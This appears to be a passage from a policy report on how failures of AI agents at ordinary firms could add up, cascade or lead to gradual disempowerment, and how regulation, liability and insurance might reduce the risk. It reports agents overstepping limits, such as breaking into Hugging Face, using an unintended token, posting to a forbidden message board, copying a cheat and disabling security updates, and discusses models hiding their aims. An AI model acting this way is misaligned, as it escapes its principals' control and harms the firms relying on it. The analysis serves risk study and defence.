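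A survey suggests that unreported cases are common. According to The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026), the Harris Poll questioned 685 chief information officers in eight countries for Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI. Across all eight countries, 31% said they had seen an agent break company policy in a way that affected the business or its customers. That is about 212 companies, more than all the cases without an attacker that Halamish and Tokarev found in almost three years. Either firms publish very few of their incidents or the survey's threshold was so low that a single unapproved email to a customer might have counted.

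Among British respondents the share was 53%. Only 49% of them could produce an audit trail of what an agent had done, and 68% said it would take more than 24 hours to detect a malicious agent. The British sample may have been small. An earlier survey in the series included 75 British officers, according to IT Brief New Zealand, and with a sample that size the true share could be from about 42% to 64%. The earlier survey also covered only companies with revenue above $500 million, which have far more staff to watch their agents than a wholesaler does.

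### Attackers with agents of their own

Attacks by people using AI agents rose sharply in the autumn of 2026. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" since September, as attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October. In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, so the daily rate had grown about eightfold. AI probably played a part in many of these breaches, but the figures do not count them separately.

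The British centre judged that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not of a new kind. It said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. This is some evidence that attackers do not yet have methods that no firm can resist.

The judgement is less comforting for firms that do not follow good practice. Vakulov (2026), in *AI Agents Are Accelerating Cyberattacks*, writes that agents shorten the time between discovering a weakness and exploiting it. The wholesaler may install security updates whenever the office manager has a free afternoon, which is safe only while attackers take longer than that to exploit a weakness. If a firm resists 99% of attempts, attackers who make ten attempts a year have about a 10% chance of getting in, but those who make 100 have a 63% chance. An intruder who gets in can also take over any standing permissions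 the firm's own agent holds.

### Many small losses

The simplest way for local failures to become a very large harm is to add up. For that to happen, many firms would have to be using agents that can do damage, most of those firms would have to lose money, the losses could not offset one another, and the firms would have to keep using the agents.

The United States has about six million businesses with employees. If 6% of them use agents regularly, as the McKinsey and Census Bureau figures suggest, that makes 360,000 firms. The table shows roughly what their losses would add up to if every one of them lost the same amount in a single year, in an economy of roughly $30 trillion.

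| Loss at each firm | Comparable case | Total | Share of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,200 | A coding agent that kept retrying for three hours | $1.5 billion | 0.005% |
| $47,000 | One of the runaway bills in Cyera's collection | $17 billion | 0.06% |
| $441,000 | A cryptocurrency transfer in Wang and colleagues' collection | $159 billion | 0.5% |

Even if every firm had one of the worst recorded losses, as in the last row, the result would fall well short of a national breakdown. That scenario is also very unlikely, because most small firms would switch off an agent long before it had cost them $441,000. The weakest step in this path to catastrophe is the requirement that firms keep running their agents as losses mount.

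Firms might carry on if they didn't notice the damage. Suppose the wholesaler discovers in June that its agent has been entering wrong stock and customer details since January. Every backup since January contains some of the errors, so the firm has no recent clean copy to restore. Only 23 of Cyera's cases were silent like this, but people are least likely to discover and report such cases.

Firms' mistakes may also be less independent than they look. Wang and colleagues rebuilt 96 incidents as offline tests and paired nearly every test with a version that removed only the hazard blamed for the harm. Five models from four developers repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs when the hazard was present, and in at most 1% when it was absent. Two firms using different models can therefore lose data in the same way if their systems contain the same hazard.

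The same tests give a reason for optimism. All five models did less harm when a warning after each tool output named the hazard and what it would cause, and the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell to 2%. An equally long note that did not mention the hazard left the rates between 83% and 98%. A vendor could add such a warning for all its customers at once.

### A cascade between connected agents

Losses can grow much faster if one agent's failure causes the next. Suppose the wholesaler's agent wrongly lists a popular glass as discontinued. Restaurants' agents cancel their standing orders, and the glassmaker's agent responds to the drop in orders by cutting production. This becomes a large cascade only if agents accept the information they receive, pass the problem to more than one other agent on average, and do so before a person steps in.

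Nagaraj and Lee show that contagion between agents has a threshold. In the simplest version, each agent is connected to c others and passes a fault to each with probability q. One faulty agent then affects cq others on average, they affect (cq)² more, and so on. If cq is below 1, these numbers shrink at each step and the spread dies out, but if it is above 1, the fault can keep spreading until most of the agents it reaches already have it.

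With c = 4 and q = 0.2, cq is 0.8. One faulty agent leads on average to 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 affected agents, including itself, however large the network is. With q = 0.5, cq is 2 and the numbers double at each step at first. In a large network with random connections, the share S of agents that a large outbreak reaches satisfies:

1 − S = e^(−cqS)

The left side is the share of agents that escape the fault, and the right side is the chance that none of an agent's affected contacts passes it on. For cq = 2, the solution is S ≈ 0.80.

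| Chance of passing the fault on (q), with c = 4 | cq | Share of agents a large outbreak reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | No large outbreak |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 31% |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 80% |

Near the threshold, modest precautions have a large effect. Cutting q from 0.3 to 0.2 prevents large outbreaks. Firms can lower c by segmenting the network, and q by using systems different enough that a fault in one does not affect another. But the average number of connections can understate the risk. If most agents have four connections but one software vendor's agent deals with 10,000 firms, a fault that reaches the vendor will spread to about 2,000 of them even at q = 0.2.

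Nagaraj and Lee add that an agent can influence others through what it tells them as well as through technical connections. If persuasion alone is contagious enough, dividing up the technical network no longer contains the outbreak. The danger grows if agents defer more to one another under stress, as people sometimes do in a bank run.

Nobody has published a measurement of c or q for agents in different businesses, and the incident collections contain little that would help. Only eight of Wang and colleagues' 199 cases came from settings with several agents. Cascades may also be hard to recognise in current records, where a chain of failures at six companies could look like six unrelated incidents. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which draws on 23 experts, concludes that many agent incidents will remain hard to understand unless reports describe delegation, memory and interactions between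 agents.

Some of the best experimental evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who tested the first step in the Hugging Face incident. They gave 70 agents separate tasks and told half of them that their decryption keys had gone to other agents by mistake. The configuration listed a message board that nobody had told the agents to use. All 35 agents without a key read messages there, and 11 posted requests for help. When the configuration listed a read-only mirror in place of the board, none of 70 agents posted. When the researchers changed the wording slightly and added a rule against messaging other workers, 39 of 50 agents without a key still posted.

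The requests achieved nothing, because across all the runs none of the 233 agents that held a key opened the board. Agents looked for contact when they had a problem and otherwise kept working, so q was effectively zero. That is encouraging, but agents that have to read one another's work may behave differently. In Vaid's experiments with shared work, almost every agent copied a cheat after seeing it accepted.

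When an error at one ordinary firm doesn't spread to another, the most likely reason is that the second firm didn't act on it. A glassmaker that sees orders collapse will usually phone a customer before it shuts a production line. Credit limits, stock limits and 30-day payment terms also give people time to notice the error. Competition could gradually remove these delays if firms that let agents settle everything overnight win business from firms that wait.

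Who has the power to stop a cascade depends on where it happens. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents that one organisation governs, agents that several organisations run under shared rules, and agents that meet on the open internet. An organisation can shut down its own agents, and members of a marketplace can agree in advance on when to suspend trading. On the open internet, nobody has authority over all the agents involved.

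### One model with access to many firms

A harmful model would not need to spread from firm to firm if thousands of firms had already given it access. The model might have aims its developer did not intend, or an outsider might have tampered with it. To cause a catastrophe, it would have to pass the developer's tests, hold useful permissions at many firms, act at many of them before anyone reacted, and do damage that the victims could not undo.

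Two of these conditions are already plausible. Most of the prominent agents run on a few model families, and firms often give agents more access than their tasks need. There is much less evidence of harmful aims. Most of the agents in Wang and colleagues' 72 harmful cases were trying to complete an assigned task, as were OpenAI's agents when they broke into Hugging Face. But a model that concealed its aims well would not appear in such a collection, so the absence of cases is only weakly reassuring.

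Tampering is easier to study. In the rebuilt incidents, the five models caused the reported harm most often when a tool or package they relied on was malicious or had changed after approval. This happened in 49% to 73% of those runs, compared with 18% to 33% across all the tests. These cases involve components attached to the model rather than the model itself, but the result could be the same for the firm.

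Simultaneous failures would also be worse than the same failures spread over a year, because firms share the engineers who repair their systems. Suppose an integrator has 300 clients and ten engineers, and restoring one client takes an engineer a day. A client that fails alone is working again the next day, but if all 300 fail together, the last ones wait 30 working days. PocketOS's customers got through a Saturday using payment records and confirmation emails, but few small firms could operate that way for six weeks.

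Nagaraj and Lee conclude that if damage of this kind is irreversible and no reviewer can intercept the action that causes it, monitoring does not reduce the risk, and only removing the ability to take that action does. Better detection can even push an attacker with fixed resources towards irreversible harms. The conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions, and software companies can change whether those assumptions hold. Railway, for example, made deletions reversible by adding a 48-hour delay during which customers can cancel them.

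The weakest step in the argument is from the failure of many firms to the ruin of a country. Agents like the wholesaler's could bankrupt thousands of small businesses, which would be a national emergency, but most of these businesses control nothing that a country needs from hour to hour. A developer that hosts the model can also cut it off for every customer at once, although this would cause an outage and would help only if somebody understood the problem quickly. The developer couldn't cut off an open model that firms run on their own computers.

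### A slow handover of decisions

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that small, steady improvements in AI carry a substantial risk of people losing control, even if there is no fault or attack and no AI system has a hidden aim or seeks power. In their account, companies replace people with AI because it is cheaper, then use their growing economic power to influence governments and public opinion to favour more replacement, which makes the companies more powerful still. People have tended to be looked after partly because societies depended on them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that pressure to weaken as AI takes over human roles.

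Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, described a similar process in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In one of its stories, companies automate management as well as production, and the most automated ones outcompete the others. They come to trade mainly with one another, forming what Critch calls a "production web". Output grows for years, but nobody understands the web well enough to redirect it, and it gradually uses up resources that people need but machines do not.

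The wholesaler's part in this would look like good management. Its agent starts by correcting invoices and later sets prices and chooses suppliers. The office manager retires and the firm doesn't hire a replacement. Suppose agents come to save each wholesaler 3% of sales, and competition forces them to pass the saving on to restaurants as lower prices. A firm with a 2% profit margin that went back to using clerks would then lose 1% on everything it sold. Even an owner who disliked relying on agents couldn't afford to stop unless competitors stopped too.

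Kulveit and colleagues do not think it would be enough for an AI system to truly serve its owner and warn about where all this was heading. In the wholesaler's case, the owner already knows about the problem, and a warning doesn't restore the lost margin. A law requiring that people make certain decisions would let all the wholesalers change course together, since no firm would then lose business to a rival by complying. Governments have used laws this way before, to limit working hours. The disagreement is therefore about whether governments would still be willing and able to act. Kulveit and colleagues doubt it because automated companies would by then have so much influence over policy, and they write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

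*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions the assumptions behind the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues and another by Kasirzadeh, in which comparatively mild harms from AI accumulate. It finds that accounts of this kind assume, openly or not, that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. This is a strong assumption, because AI development needs chip factories, electricity and customers with money, and a society in serious disorder might stop providing them.

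*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that people can be numerous and prosperous and still lose meaningful influence over where civilisation is going, but that the loss is permanent only if they also have no realistic way to regain that influence. This distinction helps to locate the weakest step in the argument from ordinary failures to catastrophe, because people often hand over decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules or take the decisions back. A wholesaler whose agent sets prices has delegated a great deal, but its owner can still sell the firm, vote or support a new law.

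The evidence so far covers only the start of this process. Few firms say AI has reduced their workforce, and employees still seem to start most business use of AI during working hours. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation of slow change, but gradual disempowerment would also be slow and would look much the same in its early stages. A more useful warning sign would be firms that can no longer do a job without their agents. Researchers could test for this by asking firms to run their order desks by hand for a day.

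### Whether banks and power companies have to be involved

Small losses are most dangerous when the same few institutions bear them. If a few insurers had covered all 360,000 firms in the earlier example, a loss of $159 billion could bankrupt those insurers even if they used no agents themselves. Firms that had never used an agent would then lose their cover too.

A cascade is much more dangerous in finance or electricity because people have so little time to respond. Electricity supply and demand have to match from second to second, whereas a restaurant's order can wait until morning. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) consider a power grid in which AI agents trade energy. The agents may make the market unstable by following one another's trades, or keep prices high without agreeing to. Darius and colleagues warn that a mistake in such a grid could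 black out a large area. These scenarios are hypothetical, and they assume that grid operators would let agents act without the safety limits that now protect the network.

A single harmful model almost certainly could not stop a country's payments or power without access to the organisations that run them. Food is a possible exception, because a city depends on its food wholesalers collectively, even though no single one is critical, and many of them might buy the same accounting package. A slow handover of decisions to AI would not depend on any particular industry, but it would be harder to reverse if it included banks, because they decide which businesses get credit.

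Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. Even if power stations and hospitals kept agents out of their own operations, they could still be exposed to agents at ordinary firms, because they rely on small contractors. A heating company with 15 employees may have a login to a hospital's building controls to deal with faults at night. If the company gives that login to its agent, the agent can access the hospital's heating even though the hospital never chose to use an agent.

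## Who is able to reduce the risk

The heating company could keep the hospital's login away from its agent. If nobody there thought of that, the company's software vendor could build the agent to ask a person before it used an outside login, and the model's developer could train it to be more careful with building controls. An insurer could charge the heating company more until it changed the set-up, and a government could set rules for contractors with remote access to hospitals.

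| Party | What it can see | What it can change | What it gains by acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the model behaves in tests and, within privacy limits, in use | The model, for every customer at once | Fewer scandals and lawsuits, but perhaps a less obliging product |
| Software vendor or integrator | How the agent connects to customers' systems | Default permissions, approval steps and undo periods | Fewer angry customers, but extra steps can cost sales |
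| Deployer | Its own records, rules and customers | The agent's tasks and permissions, and who checks its work | Protection from its own losses, but not from losses it causes others |
| Insurer | Claims from many firms, and what applicants disclose | Prices, conditions and exclusions | Fewer claims, especially fewer at the same time |
| State | Whatever firms must report | Everyone's duties and penalties | Less harm to the public, but complaints about the cost |

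Nobody in the table knows both the model and the firm well. Reed and colleagues point out that developers know their models' limitations but not how customers will use the models, while the businesses that use them have the opposite problem. For example, a developer might know that its model tends to give way when someone insists, and the wholesaler might know that one restaurant group disputes every delivery. Only someone who knew both facts would expect the agent to give that group a refund every week.

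### The six agencies' guidance

CISA, the American cyber security agency, released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) on 1 May with the Australian Signals Directorate and four other agencies. The 30-page guidance contains over 100 recommendations and has no legal force, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026). The agencies sort the risks into five categories.

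| Risk | What can go wrong | One of the agencies' examples |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs | An attacker takes over a minor tool and uses a procurement agent's rights to approve payments |
| Design and configuration | The firm or its supplier sets the agent up insecurely | The system checks permissions only at start-up and keeps relying on an outdated approval |
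| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in a harmful way, or someone manipulates it | An agent told to keep a system running turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | Connected agents and tools pass failures on | One agent invents a result and the next ones accept it |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish what caused an action | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and their separate logs don't show which one erred |

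The agencies suggest restricting agents to low-risk tasks and asking whether a repetitive task needs doing at all, since dropping it may be safer than automating it. Until standards and testing methods mature, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency. The wholesaler could apply this by having its agent issue a separate credit note instead of overwriting an invoice, to preserve the original. It could also hold outgoing price quotes for an hour, because it cannot take back an email once a customer has read it.

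A firm without security staff could follow part of this advice. The office manager can write down what the agent must never do, give it little access at first, and decide which actions need a person's approval. The agencies insist that people, not the agent, make that last decision. Other recommendations depend on the vendor, such as giving each agent its own identity or keeping logs that the agent can't alter. Some are far beyond what a small firm can do, including attack exercises against the agent and cryptographic proof that it is running unmodified code.

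One prerequisite in the appendix is that a system include only components its owner "fully understands". No wholesaler fully understands a foundation model, so taken literally, this would rule out agents for almost every ordinary firm. The agencies also give vendors and operators a single list for deploying and operating agents, which leaves Microsoft and a 40-person wholesaler to work out who does what.

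The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has published shorter advice, which New Business reprinted. It recommends starting small, applying the firm's existing security habits and planning how to respond when an agent fails. These instructions are more realistic for an office manager, but they help less with choosing a safe product.

The full guidance may still affect small firms through their contracts. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic* (2026), another law firm's analysis, suggests that the guidance could shape the US government's purchasing rules. One proposed contract clause would require companies that supply AI to federal agencies to keep logs for at least 90 days after a security incident involving government data. A hospital could put similar terms in its heating contract without a new law.

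### What the law requires of deployers

The European Union's AI Act places duties directly on deployers, but most of them cover only high-risk systems. Reed and colleagues list five duties under Article 26: following the developer's instructions, providing competent human oversight, ensuring the quality of input data, monitoring the system and keeping logs, and suspending use if risks emerge.

None of these duties applies yet. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Even then, the rules probably won't cover the wholesaler's agent. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or if its intended use is in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice, and the list does not include correcting invoices.

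A firm can become subject to the rules by putting its agent to a new use. The wholesaler might do so by asking its agent to rank job applicants, because employment is one of the listed areas. If that changes the system's intended purpose, the wholesaler takes on the heavier duties of a provider, the Act's term for the company that supplies a system. Under amendments adopted in June 2026, the original provider must then hand over documentation, disclose known faults and give access for testing, unless it "clearly specified" that customers should not adapt the system for high-risk uses. With that exclusion, the wholesaler could have a provider's duties without knowing what the original provider knows about the system.

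Article 4 of the Act covers all AI systems, whatever their risk. Koch and Wellbrock say it requires deployers to ensure that staff have adequate AI literacy, but they wrote before the June amendments, so a firm should check the current text.

The United States has no general federal law on how businesses use agents. In April 2026, three federal banking regulators issued guidance on managing model risk. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, although banks remain responsible for controlling whatever the guidance leaves out. If banks have no detailed rules for agents, a wholesaler is unlikely to get any. State laws differ, and the one most relevant to an ordinary firm concerns liability.

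Legal scholars have a more basic complaint, that AI regulation can govern systems and procedures much more easily than an agent's individual actions. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act assumes a system has clear boundaries and fairly stable risks once it is in use, and that occasional oversight does not equip regulators to intervene in an agent's actions. Reed and colleagues add that a regulator can tell little from one breach about whether the same agent will commit another. A deployer can comply with Article 26 by having a working monitoring system, even if the agent causes harm while it is being monitored.

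*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) calls the missing safeguard "action control". It determines what an agent may do at the moment it acts, whereas access control determines which data the agent can read. Joshi and colleagues built a prototype in which software outside the model checks each action against written rules. The software can also attach a duty to a permission, such as telling the head of security whenever the agent installs a program. The check took less than 10 milliseconds, so checking every action adds little delay, but somebody still has to write the rules. The prototype also only simulated part of the check on agents' credentials.

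### Who pays when an agent errs

Older laws do apply to individual actions, though usually after the damage is done. Reed and colleagues see no basis in European data protection law for a firm to escape responsibility by blaming its agent's autonomy. The Dutch tax authority's scoring system wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection regulator rejected that argument.

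Private firms can be held responsible for harm their AI systems cause. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a bereaved customer after its website chatbot gave him wrong advice about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

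A mistaken price is less clear-cut. The United Nations has drafted a model law on automated contracts that countries can choose to adopt. It would normally hold a business to the deals its system makes, unless the other side knew or should have realised that the system was not acting as intended. The restaurant could probably keep a mistaken 10% discount, but if the wholesaler's agent offered a £60 case of glasses for 60p, the wholesaler would have a good argument for cancelling.

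A customer who has to prove negligence has a harder task, because they must show that the firm could have foreseen the harm and failed to take reasonable precautions. The wholesaler may have had no way to learn about a flaw in the model, and the developer may answer that it never knew about the wholesaler's set-up. Reed and colleagues warn that firms may even prefer not to know, since careful monitoring produces the evidence that a regulator would use against them. Regulators can reduce this temptation by being more lenient with firms that investigate and report their own failures. The UK's data protection regulator already takes self-reporting into account.

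Liability also deters a firm only up to the value of its assets. A wholesaler with £500,000 in assets can't pay for £2 million of damage, so the victims or an insurer must bear the rest.

### Insurance and certification

A firm's existing insurance policy may not cover its AI agent. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. A business owner who renews without reading the endorsements could lose cover for a customer's claim at about the time a vendor adds an agent to the firm's accounting software.

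Insurers have also begun to sell cover designed for AI. In 2025 Armilla, working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy for losses that occur when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Such cover requires a measure of expected performance. The office manager's daily samples could help provide one, but most small firms probably have no record of how often their agents are right.

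Insurers are in a good position to notice a fault that affects many firms, because they see claims from all of them. They may still miss a common invoicing error, since a firm that loses £30 a month won't file a claim. Insurers can also require simple precautions as a condition of cover, such as backups that the agent cannot delete. Such precautions are easier to verify than the quality of a model.

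Rare disasters are much harder to price. Nagaraj and Lee argue that past cyber incidents are a biased guide because most come from attackers after money, who tend to choose smaller targets. An attacker who wants to cause as much damage as possible would target a widely shared model, and past incidents may not include any such attacker. Nagaraj and Lee also argue that a flat charge for relying on a shared model is too low, since popular models attract more attacks. An insurer that copied its prices from ordinary cyber policies could make both mistakes.

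Certification could give insurers and buyers some of the information they lack. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines certification with insurance. Its certification standard for agents, AIUC-1, sets objectives that an auditor can check, such as control B006, "prevent unauthorized AI agent actions". Joshi and colleagues note that the standard doesn't specify how software should enforce these objectives. A certificate would help the wholesaler compare vendors, but only someone who examined the wholesaler's own settings could judge what the agent can reach.

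Public standards are at an earlier stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, and in May the law firm Crowell & Moring said that further guidance and standards were still in development. Until those exist, a small firm has few neutral criteria for judging a vendor's promises.

### When detection comes too late

The agencies' preference for reversible actions has some mathematical support. Nagaraj and Lee's conclusion about irreversible damage rests on a proof. Suppose an agent can pay a criminal who withdraws the money at once, and no review can intercept the payment. The average loss in the worst cases is then at least:

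θ × min{1, p/(1 − τ)}

θ is the smallest loss that counts as a disaster, p is the probability of a disaster in one agent session, and 1 − τ is again the share of cases that count as the worst. In the illustrative example, θ is $50,000, p is about 0.59% and the worst cases are the worst 1% of sessions. All the disasters fall within that 1% and make up about 59% of it, so the average loss there is at least $50,000 × 0.59, or about $30,000. Many disasters cost more than the minimum, and the average in the simulation was about $148,000, compared with the $2,500 that the firm could accept.

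More alarms, backups or review would not change any of these numbers, so the firm would need to prevent the payment by taking away the agent's ability to make it.

A harness can, however, hold a payment until a person approves it. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that if review blocks a disaster with probability q, the minimum is multiplied by 1 − q. In their example, the simulated average falls in the same proportion because all the disasters still lie within the worst 1%. To get from $148,000 to $2,500, review would have to block about 98% of disasters, even if the agent caused no other losses.

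Anthropic's experiment with dangerous coding commands gives a rough idea of whether real reviewers could do that. The table applies the experiment's results to Nagaraj and Lee's example.

| Review before the action | Share of disasters blocked | Average loss in the worst 1% of sessions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $148,000 |
| A person approving each action | 13.6% | $128,000 |
| An automated check | 89% | $16,000 |
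| Both, if their errors are independent | 90.5% | $14,000 |
| Review good enough for this firm | 98.3% | $2,500 |

Review therefore helps much more than the theorem allows, but still not enough for this firm. However, payments differ from coding commands, and an office manager who approves two large payments a week may read them properly. The dollar amounts are also invented, so weaker review could be enough for a firm with rarer disasters.

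Once review can block the action, the same calculation applies to review and to removing a permission, and what matters is which one blocks more. Removing a permission fully prevents an action only if the agent has no other route to it. The PocketOS agent, for example, found a token that nobody had meant it to use.

Limits on payments would make detection more useful, just as a cap on invoice changes does. If the agent can pay out at most £200 at a time, five times an hour, an alarm within the hour limits the loss to £1,000.

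### Why firms spend too little on prevention

Nagaraj and Lee's second result is that when a fault can spread from one firm to others, each firm invests too little in prevention, because it pays the whole cost and other firms get part of the benefit. The shortfall is proportional to the firm's systemic reach, which is roughly how much of the network a fault there could affect.

Suppose the wholesaler's agent has a 10% chance each year of a fault that spreads to four other firms and costs each of the five £10,000. A control that prevents the fault is worth £1,000 a year to the wholesaler and £5,000 a year to all five firms together. If the control costs £2,000 a year, the wholesaler will reasonably decline it, although the group would be £3,000 better off with it. If a software vendor's agent could pass the same fault to 2,000 firms, the control would save those firms an expected £2 million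 a year.

The result applies only when faults spread. If a fault stays inside the wholesaler, the wholesaler suffers most of the harm and has good reason to prevent it. Leaked customer data is an exception, because it can harm customers even if the fault never reaches another firm's agent.

Making firms liable for the losses they pass on would in principle correct their incentives, but a glassmaker whose orders collapsed might never trace the cause to one wholesaler's stock list. A legal minimum doesn't require anyone to trace losses. The calculation also suggests applying it to highly connected vendors first, since a rule for one of them could prevent more harm than the same rule for hundreds of wholesalers. Nagaraj and Lee favour supervising shared providers directly. Britain has powers to do this in finance, and Reed and colleagues expected it to designate major AI providers as critical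 third parties by the end of 2026.

### Who should bear the duty

One argument for putting most of the duty on developers and vendors is that most customers change few settings, so safe defaults protect them without any action on their part. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that some protections, such as stopping a model from reproducing sensitive training data, work better in the model than in thousands of separate products. They also cite American experience, where software companies shifted risk management onto users who lacked the practical control to do it.

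Default safety settings chosen by vendors make firms more dependent on those vendors. If a vendor's new safety check mistakes genuine refunds for fraud, refunds stop at every firm that uses it at the same time. Using several vendors helps only if they do not all adopt the same check. A default that is too strict can also push employees towards personal agents that the firm doesn't know about.

Deployers have local knowledge that suppliers lack. Koch and Wellbrock argue that a firm can buy a model but can't outsource its understanding of how its own invoices and customer exceptions work. Yet the minimum controls they propose for small and medium-sized companies include 14 items, among them a risk classification, an audit trail, a process for managing model changes and a way to shut the agent down. Each item is sensible, but an office manager who has to produce all 14 may well fill in a template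 and never look at it again. Reed and colleagues warn that governance of this kind can become a performance.

Reed and colleagues would keep the business that uses the AI primarily responsible, and would give its suppliers duties based on how much they contribute to the risk, what they know and how able they are to prevent harm. This is fair, but a court would need experts to divide the responsibility, and a dispute over a £3,000 loss could cost more than the loss. Small firms would be better off with fixed duties that everyone knows in advance.

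The incidents so far suggest how to divide those duties. In the PocketOS and Replit cases, the firm could not easily have made deletion safe, but the supplier later did so for all its customers. In Voroshilov's simulation, only the asset manager knew which clients had consented to marketing, and none of the four inexpensive controls would have worked without that knowledge. Suppliers should therefore have to offer narrow permissions, make destructive actions reversible by default, keep usable logs and give notice before they change a model. Deployers should have to choose suitable tasks, name a person responsible for each agent and write down the rules that only they know.

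A supplier's minimum limits need not create much new dependence if each firm can add stricter ones in its own software. The heating company's vendor could require a person's approval before any agent turns off a boiler. The hospital would still have to tell the company which wards cannot go without heat for even an hour.
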